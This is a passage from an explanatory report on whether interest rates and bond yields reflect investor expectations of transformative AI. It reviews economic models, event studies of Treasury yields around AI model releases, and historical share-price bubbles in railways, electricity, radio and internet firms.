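Rich people might also save more rather than less. Andrews and Farboodi note that wealthy households consume a smaller share of their income, so if AI makes them wealthier, demand for safe assets rises. Caballero's model of the AI boom includes this effect, which, unlike Maresca's mechanism, can lower interest rates without making anyone poorer.

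Another objection is that money may buy better things after transformative AI. Nicholas Decker, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better and entirely new products as well as more of the old ones. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more to people then than now, and they would save to buy those treatments. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect. So could a strong concern for status, since a person who cares only about being richer than the neighbours gains nothing when everybody gets richer. They note that the risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

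New products have always been part of growth, though, and real yields have still tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. For Decker's effect to reverse that link, AI would have to bring a much larger share of its benefits through new products than past technologies did, which might be true in medicine.

Even central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised an estimate of the long-run real rate in 2025 because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which allows lower rates. The newsletter The Overshoot draws a different lesson from the 1990s, the last time a new technology raised productivity growth. It argues that real rates might have to rise by more than inflation expectations fall,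 depending on how profitable the new technology makes investment. Warsh's argument applies mostly to the next few years, because the Fed can hold short-term rates down for a while but has much less control over a 30-year real yield.

### A race to save before AI arrives

Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had earlier modelled a way for AI to raise interest rates far more than Chow and colleagues expected. In the model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. The income workers used to earn then goes to whoever controls the AI, and the households that are wealthiest on that day control the most. In the main case, a household 10% richer than another gets 10% more of that income.

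Every household therefore tries to get ahead of the others before AI arrives. They all save more, so none gains on the rest, and all consume less in the meantime. Despite the extra saving, borrowers have to offer a very high interest rate to sell bonds, because only ownership of capital, such as factories and machines, counts towards a household's share of the AI.

Using timelines from Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assuming 30% productivity growth after AI arrives, Maresca found that one-year real rates would rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. The race makes short-term rates informative too. In the model of Chow and colleagues, these rates don't change until growth is about to jump, but in Maresca's model they rise as soon as people think growth might jump.

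This has not happened. Forecasters in 2026 expected a real US policy rate, the short-term rate that the Fed controls, of about 1%, up from about 0.7% in January, according to Haver Analytics. If the model is right, hardly any investors believe the timelines that Maresca put into it. If it's wrong, the most likely reason is its treatment of bonds. A household that saw AI coming could sell bonds to buy shares the day before it arrived, and governments might tax the winners under a rule that counted bonds as wealth.

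Maresca's two models give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about who will own the AI and how. In the race model, all households have the same chance to compete, and bonds don't help them do so. In the later model, people who already own risky assets pull ahead, and the rest want safe assets. An economist who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth can't be sure whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers real yields. Expecting extinction still seems more likely to raise them, because none of these objections gives people a reason to save for a time when nobody will be alive.

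### Whether investors would act on such a belief

All of this assumes that bond buyers think about such scenarios, but many of them don't have to. Pension funds and insurers buy long bonds to match what they have promised to pay, and central banks buy them as a matter of policy. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

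Chow and colleagues reply that only some traders need to think about it, because anyone who thought real rates were too low could profit by betting that they would rise. They estimate that traders could make more than $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone if investors were wrong. People who thought rates were too low could also borrow at those rates and spend the money, for instance on making AI safer.

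That works less well as the bet gets closer to paying out. A trader who bets on extinction can't collect. After twenty years of 30% growth, the average person would be about 400 times as rich, so with *γ* at 1, winnings from a bet on a boom would be worth a four-hundredth as much to the trader. To make money that still matters, the trader needs other investors to change their minds well before AI transforms the economy.

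Small disagreements are also hard to profit from. Someone who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI when everybody else sees none thinks the 30-year yield should be 0.35 points higher. Over the past five years, deficits, central banks and other causes have moved real yields by about ten times that. A fund that made this bet would mostly be betting on those other causes, so it has little reason to correct such a small error. Chow and colleagues had a larger error in mind, with investors ignoring a chance of 50% or more, and that would be worth correcting.

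A trader who took the bet in January 2023 by selling long-term inflation-linked bonds short would have made money by August 2026. Yields rose from 1.6% to 3% over that period, so a 30-year bond that paid a single sum at maturity would have lost about a quarter of its real value. But most of the rise in yields seems to have had causes other than AI, so the profit doesn't show that the view of AI behind the bet was right.

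## How government bonds move when new AI models are released

The level of a bond yield can't show how much investors' views of AI matter, because many other things also affect it. Economists try to isolate one cause with an event study, which compares a price shortly before a dated piece of news with the same price shortly after. Slow-moving influences such as an ageing population hardly change in a few weeks, but investors' information can.

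An analyst can learn very little from bond moves around a single model release, because other news can also move bonds on those days. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Averaging over many releases makes the effects of unrelated news roughly cancel out, provided that news doesn't tend to coincide with the releases.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too.

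A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yield raises the price of a 30-year bond that pays a single sum by about 3%. Bond prices always rise when yields fall, so MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* is wrong to report that prices fell.

### How unusual the falls were

The labs release models so often that the periods around the dates overlap. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by splitting each day's change in yield among all the releases near it:

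$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-30}^{30} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in a yield on day $t$, $\tau$ runs over the release dates, and $\alpha_j$ is the typical change $j$ trading days after a release, or before it if $j$ is negative. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\}$ is 1 if day $t$ is $j$ trading days after release $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the rest of that day's change. For example, 26 February 2025 was two trading days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one before GPT-4.5, so that day's change counts towards both $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_{-1}$. The sum of the $\alpha_j$ is the total change around a typical release.

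Yields might have fallen that much by chance. To check this with a permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and repeated the calculation on each set. If hardly any fake set produces a change as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

The permutation test treats release dates as random within each year, but labs may hurry out a model when a rival releases one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ran a time-shift test. They kept the real dates, with their clustering, and slid the yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lined up with yields from some other time. This test assumes that yields behave much the same way throughout. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, which leaves only 22 of the 30 dates.

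The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many bonds. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side: permutation | Time shift | 30 trading days either side: permutation | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
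| 13 after which they expected it later | 97.6% | 100% | 74.4% | 100% |

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is respectable over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi split the releases using a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on tests of knowledge. They checked whether the median forecast moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13.

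A clear result in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially with only 13 events in the second. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the rankings was 0.61 over the shorter window, so yields tended to fall more when forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier by a larger amount. Over the longer window the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

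### What the 2025 version found

In their September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi had only 15 usable dates, all in 2023 and 2024, and counted the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a fifth lab. They used the median change instead of the average, over a window of 15 trading days either side of each date. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points in that sample too. But the fall in the ten-year Treasury yield had a 15% probability of arising by chance, and that probability was below 10% only for the 20-year and 30-year yields. For the 2024 dates alone, the falls were no longer statistically significant by the end of the window.

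Andrews told MIT Sloan that a fall was "very, very surprising", because rising growth expectations had seemed the most likely finding. The larger sample makes the fall harder to dismiss as a quirk of two years, but the two versions share many dates, so they are not independent tests.

### What the simplest model implies

Government bond yields fell when new AI models were released, most clearly when forecasters thought general AI had come closer. Under the formula that links real yields to growth, faster AI progress should instead raise yields, whether investors expect a boom or fear extinction.

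One response is to keep the formula and accept what it implies about beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi studied forward yields, the yearly rates that investors can lock in today for a period starting in ten years and ending in year *h*. In their model, the change around a release is roughly

$$\Delta f_h \approx \Delta\delta + \gamma\,\Delta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 (h-10)\,\Delta\sigma_g^2$$

As in the interest-rate formula, *δ* is extinction risk, *g* is growth and *γ* is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Here *δ* also covers a world so rich that an extra dollar is worthless, because bonds would be worthless in either case. The new term, $\sigma_g^2$, is uncertainty about the long-run growth rate. This uncertainty compounds over time, so it would lower distant yields more than nearer ones, whereas a change in *δ* or *g* would shift all yields equally.

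The forward yields shifted down by 0.098 points with almost no tilt, so rising uncertainty doesn't explain the fall. Only about one in 75 sets of fake dates produced a shift that low. With each release, investors either cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 points (with *γ* at 2), or did some of both.

These numbers are small for a single release, but their total over 30 releases is too large to believe, whether it is applied to growth or to extreme outcomes. It would take 1.47 points off yearly growth, which is most of the roughly 2% a year that forecasters expect for the US economy. Applied to extreme outcomes instead, it would take 2.93 points off their yearly probability. Unless investors were raising that probability at other times, they must have put it at 2.9% or more in late 2022. Over 30 years, that comes to a 59% chance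 of extinction or limitless wealth, at a time when the 30-year real yield was only 1.6%.

Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they looked for other signs that the model was incomplete. If extinction made ordinary Treasuries and TIPS worthless, a change in its probability would move their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS at maturities of about nine years or more, so investors probably also lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

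### Gains that go to wealthy savers

In other models, yields can fall on good news about AI. This happens in Maresca's later model because AI makes the people who buy safe bonds poorer, and in Caballero's because it makes heavy savers richer.

In the July 2026 version of the model, Caballero supposes that capital owners value wealth for its own sake. The long-run interest rate is then

$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

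where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* is how much they care about being wealthy. Suppose *ρ* is 5% and *θW* is 1, which gives a rate of 2.5%. If the owners' wealth doubles, the rate falls to about 1.7%. AI raises *W* because a data centre can do work that people used to be paid for, and its owner collects the income. Wages still rise in the model, since workers have more equipment to use, but their share of total income shrinks.

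Caballero's account fits the bond evidence less well than it first appears to. Andrews and Farboodi cite it for the idea that AI raises saving and lowers rates, which matches the emphasis of the January 2026 abstract. In the July version, rates rise while companies are building AI capital and fall only after the economy has installed enough of it. If investors were pricing in that sequence, good news about AI should raise short-term real yields and lower long-term ones. Around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, TIPS yields instead fell at every maturity, and most at the shortest.

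### AI that makes Treasuries safer

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, April 2026) argues that faster growth makes US government debt more valuable because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. Tax brackets rise with inflation but not with real incomes, so growth pushes people into higher brackets. Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments rise only with prices once someone has retired. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

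Reversing this calculation, they estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, even allowing for higher real interest rates. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by 0.7 percentage points, or by about one point according to another passage in the article.

The fall in bond yields around AI model releases can imply higher or lower expected growth, depending on the economic model. Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days, across the 17 releases in an earlier Andrews and Farboodi sample. By their conversion, investors would need to raise their expectations of yearly growth by only about 0.01 points to produce that fall. In the simplest model, a similar fall implies a cut in expected growth of 0.05 to 0.1 points.

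The argument depends heavily on what Congress does. If it gave the extra revenue back, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, bondholders would gain little. The argument also depends on surpluses after 2055, because the projected budget balances of the next 30 years are worth minus $12.5 trillion today. The calculation sets those later surpluses at whatever level makes the total equal the debt's market value of about $32 trillion.

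Andrews and Farboodi tested whether releases make US debt safer by looking at credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's failure to pay. Safer debt should cost less to insure, but the price of five-year insurance barely moved. This is weaker evidence against a safety effect than it seems, because default swaps don't insure against inflation or forced low interest rates, which bondholders fear more than missed payments. Lustig (2026) reports in *America's Risky Debt* that Treasury yields rise on news of larger deficits while default swaps show no systematic reaction.

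Corporate bonds give a better test of whether Treasuries alone became safer. If they did, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the 17 "faster" releases, but it narrowed slightly. That doesn't rule out safer Treasuries, because news about AI could have made the companies look safer too.

This effect is also limited, because an inflation-linked bond never pays more than it promised, however much tax the government collects. Better public finances can only make the payment more certain, while a jump in growth to 30% would make it nearly worthless. The public-finance argument therefore applies only to modest improvements in growth.

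### Open-weight models and the opposite pattern

Nearly all the releases in the 2025 version were closed models, which customers can use only through the lab or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added open releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The pooled effect was about zero.

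| Change in 30-year yield, from 15 trading days before release to 15 after | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | down 0.13 to 0.18 points | up 0.11 to 0.15 points |
| TIPS | down 0.07 to 0.10 points | up 0.07 to 0.09 points |

The rise around open models is the less certain of the two results, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between the two kinds of release was more robust.

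Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if yields depended only on how capable AI was becoming, both kinds of release should move them in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may also care about who will profit from AI. A better closed model could concentrate profits in a few labs, which would fit the explanation about wealthy savers, while a better open model could lead many ordinary companies to borrow and build their own systems, which would push yields up.

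Open models tend to trail the best closed ones and often come from China. Björkegren tested whether yields responded to a model's score, its distance from the frontier or, among open models, its country of origin, and found no consistent pattern. The response also did not differ meaningfully by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, though the two samples differ. Among closed models, Björkegren's estimates are in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's but very imprecise.

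When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result was less statistically significant. Björkegren's estimate of zero therefore depends partly on which open models an analyst includes.

### Weaknesses in the design

Treasury yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when the public hasn't seen the model. Some outsiders have, including the evaluator METR, which received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its launch. But a handful of testers can't move the Treasury market by themselves, and two weeks is a long time for a leak to spread among bond traders without the labs' plans becoming public. Something unrelated could have been pushing yields down. However, Lustig, Kung and Paron found that 0.066 of the 0.09-point fall in their sample came within a three-day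 window, which ties it more closely to the releases.

Each window covers about three months, with 30 trading days on each side of a release. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell inside three or four windows. The regression can separate the releases' effects only by assuming that they are all equal and add up. A minor update such as Claude Opus 4.1 therefore counts as much as GPT-5, which was released two days later.

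Andrews and Farboodi tested whether other news could explain the falls around the "faster" releases. The falls remained when they dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates in turn, though dropping some sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the falls also survived controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of news coverage. Drawing the fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that one freak event explains the result, but the sample is still only 30 events.

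*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, counts 43 days since January 2023 on which at least one of five labs released a significant model. On those days, the real forward yield for the five years starting five years ahead fell by a total of about one percentage point. It rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days. PIMCO does not test how easily chance could produce this pattern, and the fall averages only 0.023 points per release day, less than such yields often move on an ordinary day.

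AI may have pushed yields up on some days without model releases, because companies were borrowing to build data centres. Analysts partly blamed the AI building boom for a sell-off in May 2026 that took 30-year Treasury yields to their highest since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). An event study of model releases can't measure AI's total effect on yields because it misses news about borrowing, which usually arrives on other dates.

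It is also unclear which releases count as good news. If progress towards general AI lowers yields, a disappointing release should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 points around the "slower" releases and by 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. But that forecast has been above 95% since autumn 2023 and could hardly move afterwards, so the evidence for their explanation comes almost entirely from the first few releases.

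The choice of question matters too. In 2025 Andrews and Farboodi used an easier definition of general AI, and its forecast arrival dates moved earlier around releases. Forecasts for the harder definition, which are now used to sort releases into good and bad news, showed no clear movement. The forecasts also come from Metaculus users rather than bond traders, and traders may care more about how a model will affect tax revenue or wages than about when a robot passes a test.

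### Taking AI seriously without giving a date

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because yields moved on bonds with no direct connection to AI. The evidence makes it fairly likely that bond investors react to news about closed frontier models, but it is much weaker evidence that they have transformative AI in mind. If investors were reacting to AI's effect on public finances, a trader who expected AI to add only a hundredth of a percentage point to growth would also have bought Treasuries. The rise in yields around open-weight models also suggests that investors were thinking about profits and borrowing, which matter at any level of capability.

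An event study also measures only changes in belief. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of a boom from 1% to 2%, yields could move about as much as if they raised it from 30% to 31%, and economists disagree even about whether yields would rise or fall.

Estimating an arrival date would require differences between maturities, but Treasury yields fell by similar amounts across maturities around the "faster" releases. Andrews and Farboodi chose the ten-year starting point in the simplest model because the pattern of forward yields looked roughly straight from there on, so it isn't an estimate of arrival either.

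## What share prices foresaw about railways, electricity and the internet

British railway shares in the 1840s, American shares in the 1920s and internet shares in the late 1990s all soared and then collapsed. We can now compare those prices with later events to see whether investors were right that the new technology would matter, whether they expected profits too soon, whether they backed the right firms, and what someone who bought at the peak earned.

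People repeatedly cite the railway boom as a parallel, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). In the usual telling, some investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. The historians Harford consulted took a gloomier view.

### British railways in the 1840s

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and from 1835 it paid its shareholders 9–10% a year on the money they had put in. About sixty more lines followed, most planned during a speculative boom in 1836 and 1837. Share prices fell when the boom ended, but a few years later many of the lines were doing well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls the boom a wildly speculative episode that was profitable for investors. People who bought railway shares in the 1840s had therefore recently seen the sceptics proved wrong.

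*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) tracks the share prices of railways that were already running when the next boom began. An index of these shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850, when the index for other large companies was at 1,126. Parliament, which had to approve each new line, authorised 91 miles in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

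Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimated what investors must have been expecting, much as Peterson did for the AI labs:

| | 1845 | What investors implicitly expected | What happened | When railways got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | £6m | £60m by 1850–52 | £15m in 1852 | 1870s |
| Miles in service | about 2,500 | 20,000–30,000 by 1850–51 | 6,621 in 1850 | about 24,000 in the early 1920s |

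Investors were right that railways would matter, but revenue reached the level they expected about a quarter of a century late, and mileage took far longer than that. Even then, railways were a smaller share of the economy than investors had expected, because British GDP had grown in the meantime. Revenue of £60 million around 1850 would have been over 10% of GDP, while railway revenue of £109.4 million in 1905 was only 6%.

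The new lines also cost 50–100% more to build than the roughly £20,000 a mile that promoters had told investors to expect. Most brought in only £1,000–1,500 a mile each year, compared with the promoters' forecast of £2,000 (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5–5% of the building cost instead of 10%, and the companies still had to pay for coal and staff out of that.

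Choosing a sound company gave investors little protection. Established lines built branches and bought new railways, which spread their profits more thinly. Their dividends fell from 7.3% of the shareholders' original investment in July 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland fell from £120 to £20. Charles Darwin chose a stronger company, the London and North Western, but its shares still fell about 55%.

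Someone who bought shares in the established railways at the peak and reinvested every dividend had lost 44% by the end of 1850. A broader index, which leaves out dividends, fell 66% between August 1845 and April 1850.

### Whether railway investors should have known better

Odlyzko argues that investors had good evidence and ignored it. Promoters in the 1830s hired "traffic takers", who estimated a planned line's revenue from the passengers and goods already travelling by road and canal. In 1843, six large lines took in 80% of the revenue forecast for them in 1836. Odlyzko estimates that revenue was within 5–10% of the forecasts by about 1845. Anyone who applied the same method to the whole country would have seen that there wasn't enough traffic to support the new lines.

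But most people believed that traffic had always beaten the forecasts, so they saw no reason to take such estimates seriously. Odlyzko points out that they could have found their mistake with simple arithmetic. Promoters in the 1830s had mostly promised profits of 10–15%, and the lines then cost about twice as much as planned. If traffic had also been twice the forecast, profits would have matched the promises. But shares were yielding about 5% around 1845, roughly what investors should have got if costs had doubled and traffic had matched the forecast.

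*Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell, 2010) disputes that the market was irrational and concludes that there was no bubble in the economist's sense of prices above what future income justified. Campbell compared railway shares with other large companies' shares in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, allowing for differences in risk. In the 2012 version, railways looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks when judged by current dividends alone, but in none after allowing for how dividends actually changed over the next two years.

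The 2012 paper is more cautious and describes the investors as rational but short-sighted. Dividends did grow faster for two years on shares with high prices relative to their dividends, but the relationship had reversed by the fourth and fifth years. When Campbell allowed for six years of dividend changes instead of two, railways again looked overpriced in 41 weeks.

The two arguments are compatible. At a dividend yield of 4%, two years of dividends repay only about 8% of the price of a share, so investors could forecast those years well and still badly misjudge most of the share's value. Odlyzko's evidence is about the later years. Some of the bad news was unforeseeable, such as the potato blight of September 1845 and the financial crisis of 1847. But investors could have foreseen that tripling the network would hurt profits, because they were paying for the new lines themselves.

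Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake either. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used parliamentary lists of people who had signed up to fund new railways. Merchants provided 30.7% of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical amateurs, provided 1.2%. About a quarter of all members of Parliament invested. The list from the peak of the boom leaves out anyone who pledged less than £2,000, when small investors were most likely to be joining in, and subscribers could sell their shares to less experienced buyers. The lists still show that experienced people with large sums at stake funded much of the boom.

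### Electricity and radio before 1929

Electricity took even longer to pay off than the railways. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little until they had reorganised their work around electric motors. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites the economist Paul David's account of this delay.

American share prices peaked in 1901 and had lost 70% of their value after inflation by 1920, according to figures from The Economist quoted in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005). The 1901 market consisted largely of railways and heavy industry, so it was only partly a bet on electricity, and investors who bought for that reason were about twenty years early.

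Share prices rose again in the 1920s and then fell 80%, after adjusting for inflation, in the three years from 1929. *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas 2008) tested whether investors had overpaid for new inventions. It compared firms' market values with the patents they held between 1910 and 1939, and judged each patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Investors valued a firm's inventions much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and paid more for better ones. Innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s.

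If investors had overvalued inventions in particular, the crash should have cut the value of patents more than the value of factories and machines. Nicholas found no significant difference. High-technology firms also kept inventing, but their returns were not significantly better than other firms' for most of the 1930s. Investors in 1929 therefore seem to have judged fairly well which firms had useful technology. The comparison can't show whether the whole market was overpriced, because it would give the same result if patents and factories were both priced at twice their worth.

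The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the leading radio company in the United States, and in 1926 it founded NBC, the first big national radio network. Its shares rose nearly fivefold in 1928, although it had never paid a dividend on them. They peaked at about $115 in 1929 and fell to $2.50 in 1932, a loss of 98%. Meanwhile, radio kept spreading, from about 40% of American homes in 1930 to over 80% in 1940.

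RCA remained the leader in radio and later led in television, but its shares didn't regain their 1929 price until the 1960s. Its investors had picked the right technology and the right company, and radio had spread quickly. They lost nearly everything because they had paid too much just before the Depression.

Later evidence is less favorable to investors than Nicholas's. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) studied more than a million patents and found that, during bubbles, a new invention raises its owner's share price 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' shares barely move, even though the invention hurts their profits. Investors who each expect the firm they back to win can push up every firm's price at once, although the firms can't all win.

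### What internet share prices required

By February 2000, internet companies made up 6% of the value of the US stock market, though as a group they were losing money. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson calculated how fast the profits of 400 such companies would have to grow to justify their prices. Because the group had no profits, Ofek and Richardson assumed that each kind of company already earned the same profit margin as its traditional counterpart, so online shops earned the same margin as ordinary shops. Even on that generous assumption, the shares cost 605 times a year's profits.

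Suppose the shares eventually settle at 20 times profits, which was high by historical standards. The required growth is then

$$1+g=(1+r)\left(\frac{605}{20}\right)^{1/T}$$

where *g* is the yearly growth of profits, *r* is the yearly return that investors want, and *T* is the number of years the growth lasts. With a 16% return and ten years of growth, profits have to grow 63% a year. Even investors who wanted no return at all needed 41%. Between 1951 and 1998, only about 2% of American firms managed more than 31% a year for ten years, and Ofek and Richardson's figure is an average for a whole industry.

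The group included 50 online sellers, worth $72.7 billion in total on sales of $4.5 billion. To return 16% a year to investors who bought at that price and be worth 20 times profits in 2010, they would have needed profits of about $16 billion in 2010. At the 1.9% margin that Ofek and Richardson took from ordinary retailing, they would have needed sales of about $840 billion. All American retailers together sold about $170 billion online in 2010.

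Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about timing. In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted that Americans would spend $184 billion a year shopping online by 2004. The official figure for 2004, which leaves out travel bookings, was about $70 billion, and it didn't pass $184 billion until 2011. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Traffic was roughly doubling each year, and the overestimate helps explain why telecoms companies laid so much unneeded fibre-optic cable.

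The online sellers did eventually earn the $16 billion, and Amazon alone earned more than that in 2020. But to an investor who wants 16% a year, a profit that arrives ten years late is worth less than a quarter of one that arrives on time. Someone who had bought all 50 sellers also owned only a small stake in Amazon.

### Amazon, Cisco and eToys

| Company | Peak price | Fall from the peak | What a buyer at the peak had later |
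|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $107 in December 1999 | 94% by autumn 2001 | About 43 times the money by the end of 2025 |
| Cisco | $80 in March 2000 | 89% by October 2002 | The same price again in December 2025, plus dividends |
| eToys | About $84 in October 1999 | 100% | Nothing |

Investors who bought Amazon shares at their dot-com peak earned about 16% a year over 26 years, but they had to hold through a 94% loss. Cisco made most of the equipment that directed internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its yearly sales have since tripled, but its share price took 25 years to recover.

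eToys sold toys online. On its first day of trading in May 1999 investors valued it at more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. *Bubbles and Crashes* describes how investors justified its losses with a story that the whole industry shared, that a company should get big fast and profits would follow. Its sales grew from $30 million to $151 million in a year, and it went bankrupt in March 2001.

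Investors had little success in telling the winners from the losers. In February 2000 they valued each Yahoo customer three times as much as each Amazon customer, partly because they expected Yahoo to have higher profit margins. Yahoo was worth more than $100 billion at its peak, and it sold its internet business for about $4.5 billion in 2017.

A limited supply of tradable shares also held prices up. *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) links the fall in internet shares to the expiry of lock-up agreements. In spring 2000, owners of hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares became free to sell, so pessimists no longer had to sell short to affect the price. Anthropic's lock-ups have not yet expired.

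### A boom and bust without foolish investors

A steep rise and fall in share prices doesn't prove that investors made a mistake. In Pastor and Veronesi's model, shares in a new technology rise and fall this way even though everyone is rational.

In the model, a new technology appears and nobody knows whether it is better than the old one. Small companies try it out while the rest of the economy carries on as before, and investors learn from the results. The whole economy switches to the new technology only if

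$$\hat{\psi}\;\ge\;\frac{-\log(1-\kappa)}{A}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma-1)A\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

Here $\hat{\psi}$ is the current estimate of how much the technology would add to productivity, *κ* is the fraction of capital lost in switching, *γ* is risk aversion, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the remaining uncertainty, and *A* rises with the time left to use the technology. The more uncertain people are, the better the technology has to look before they adopt it.

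While the technology is small, its failure would hardly affect anyone's wealth, so investors don't demand much extra return for holding the shares. Good results push the price up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then everyone's wealth will depend on it. Investors demand a higher return for that risk, which pushes the price down again.

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, investors want an 8% return, and they expect the payments to grow 5% a year. The share is worth $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. Good news about the technology raises expected growth to 6%, and the price rises to $50. Then adoption becomes likely and investors want an 11% return, so the price falls to $20, even though all the news has been good.

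Investors in the model never expect a crash, and on average they earn a fair return. The pattern looks predictable afterwards because researchers study the technologies that succeeded. Many others never spread beyond a small scale, and people at the time couldn't tell which would succeed.

Pastor and Veronesi found much of what the model predicts. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq index's sensitivity to movements in the rest of the market roughly doubled, its volatility tripled, and the volatility of older companies' shares doubled. The Nasdaq and the older companies' shares both reached their low in 2002, and US productivity growth then accelerated. American railway shares showed a similar pattern around 1857, when the railways had begun to expand west of the Mississippi.

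Other explanations fit these facts too. Volatility rises in almost any crash, and 1857 was also the year of a banking panic. British railways fit the model less well. Under the model, their tendency to move with the rest of the market should be strongest when prices reach their low. By one of Campbell's measures, it was strongest in 1845, when prices peaked. Another measure, which counts railways as part of the market, peaks in 1844 and 1850.

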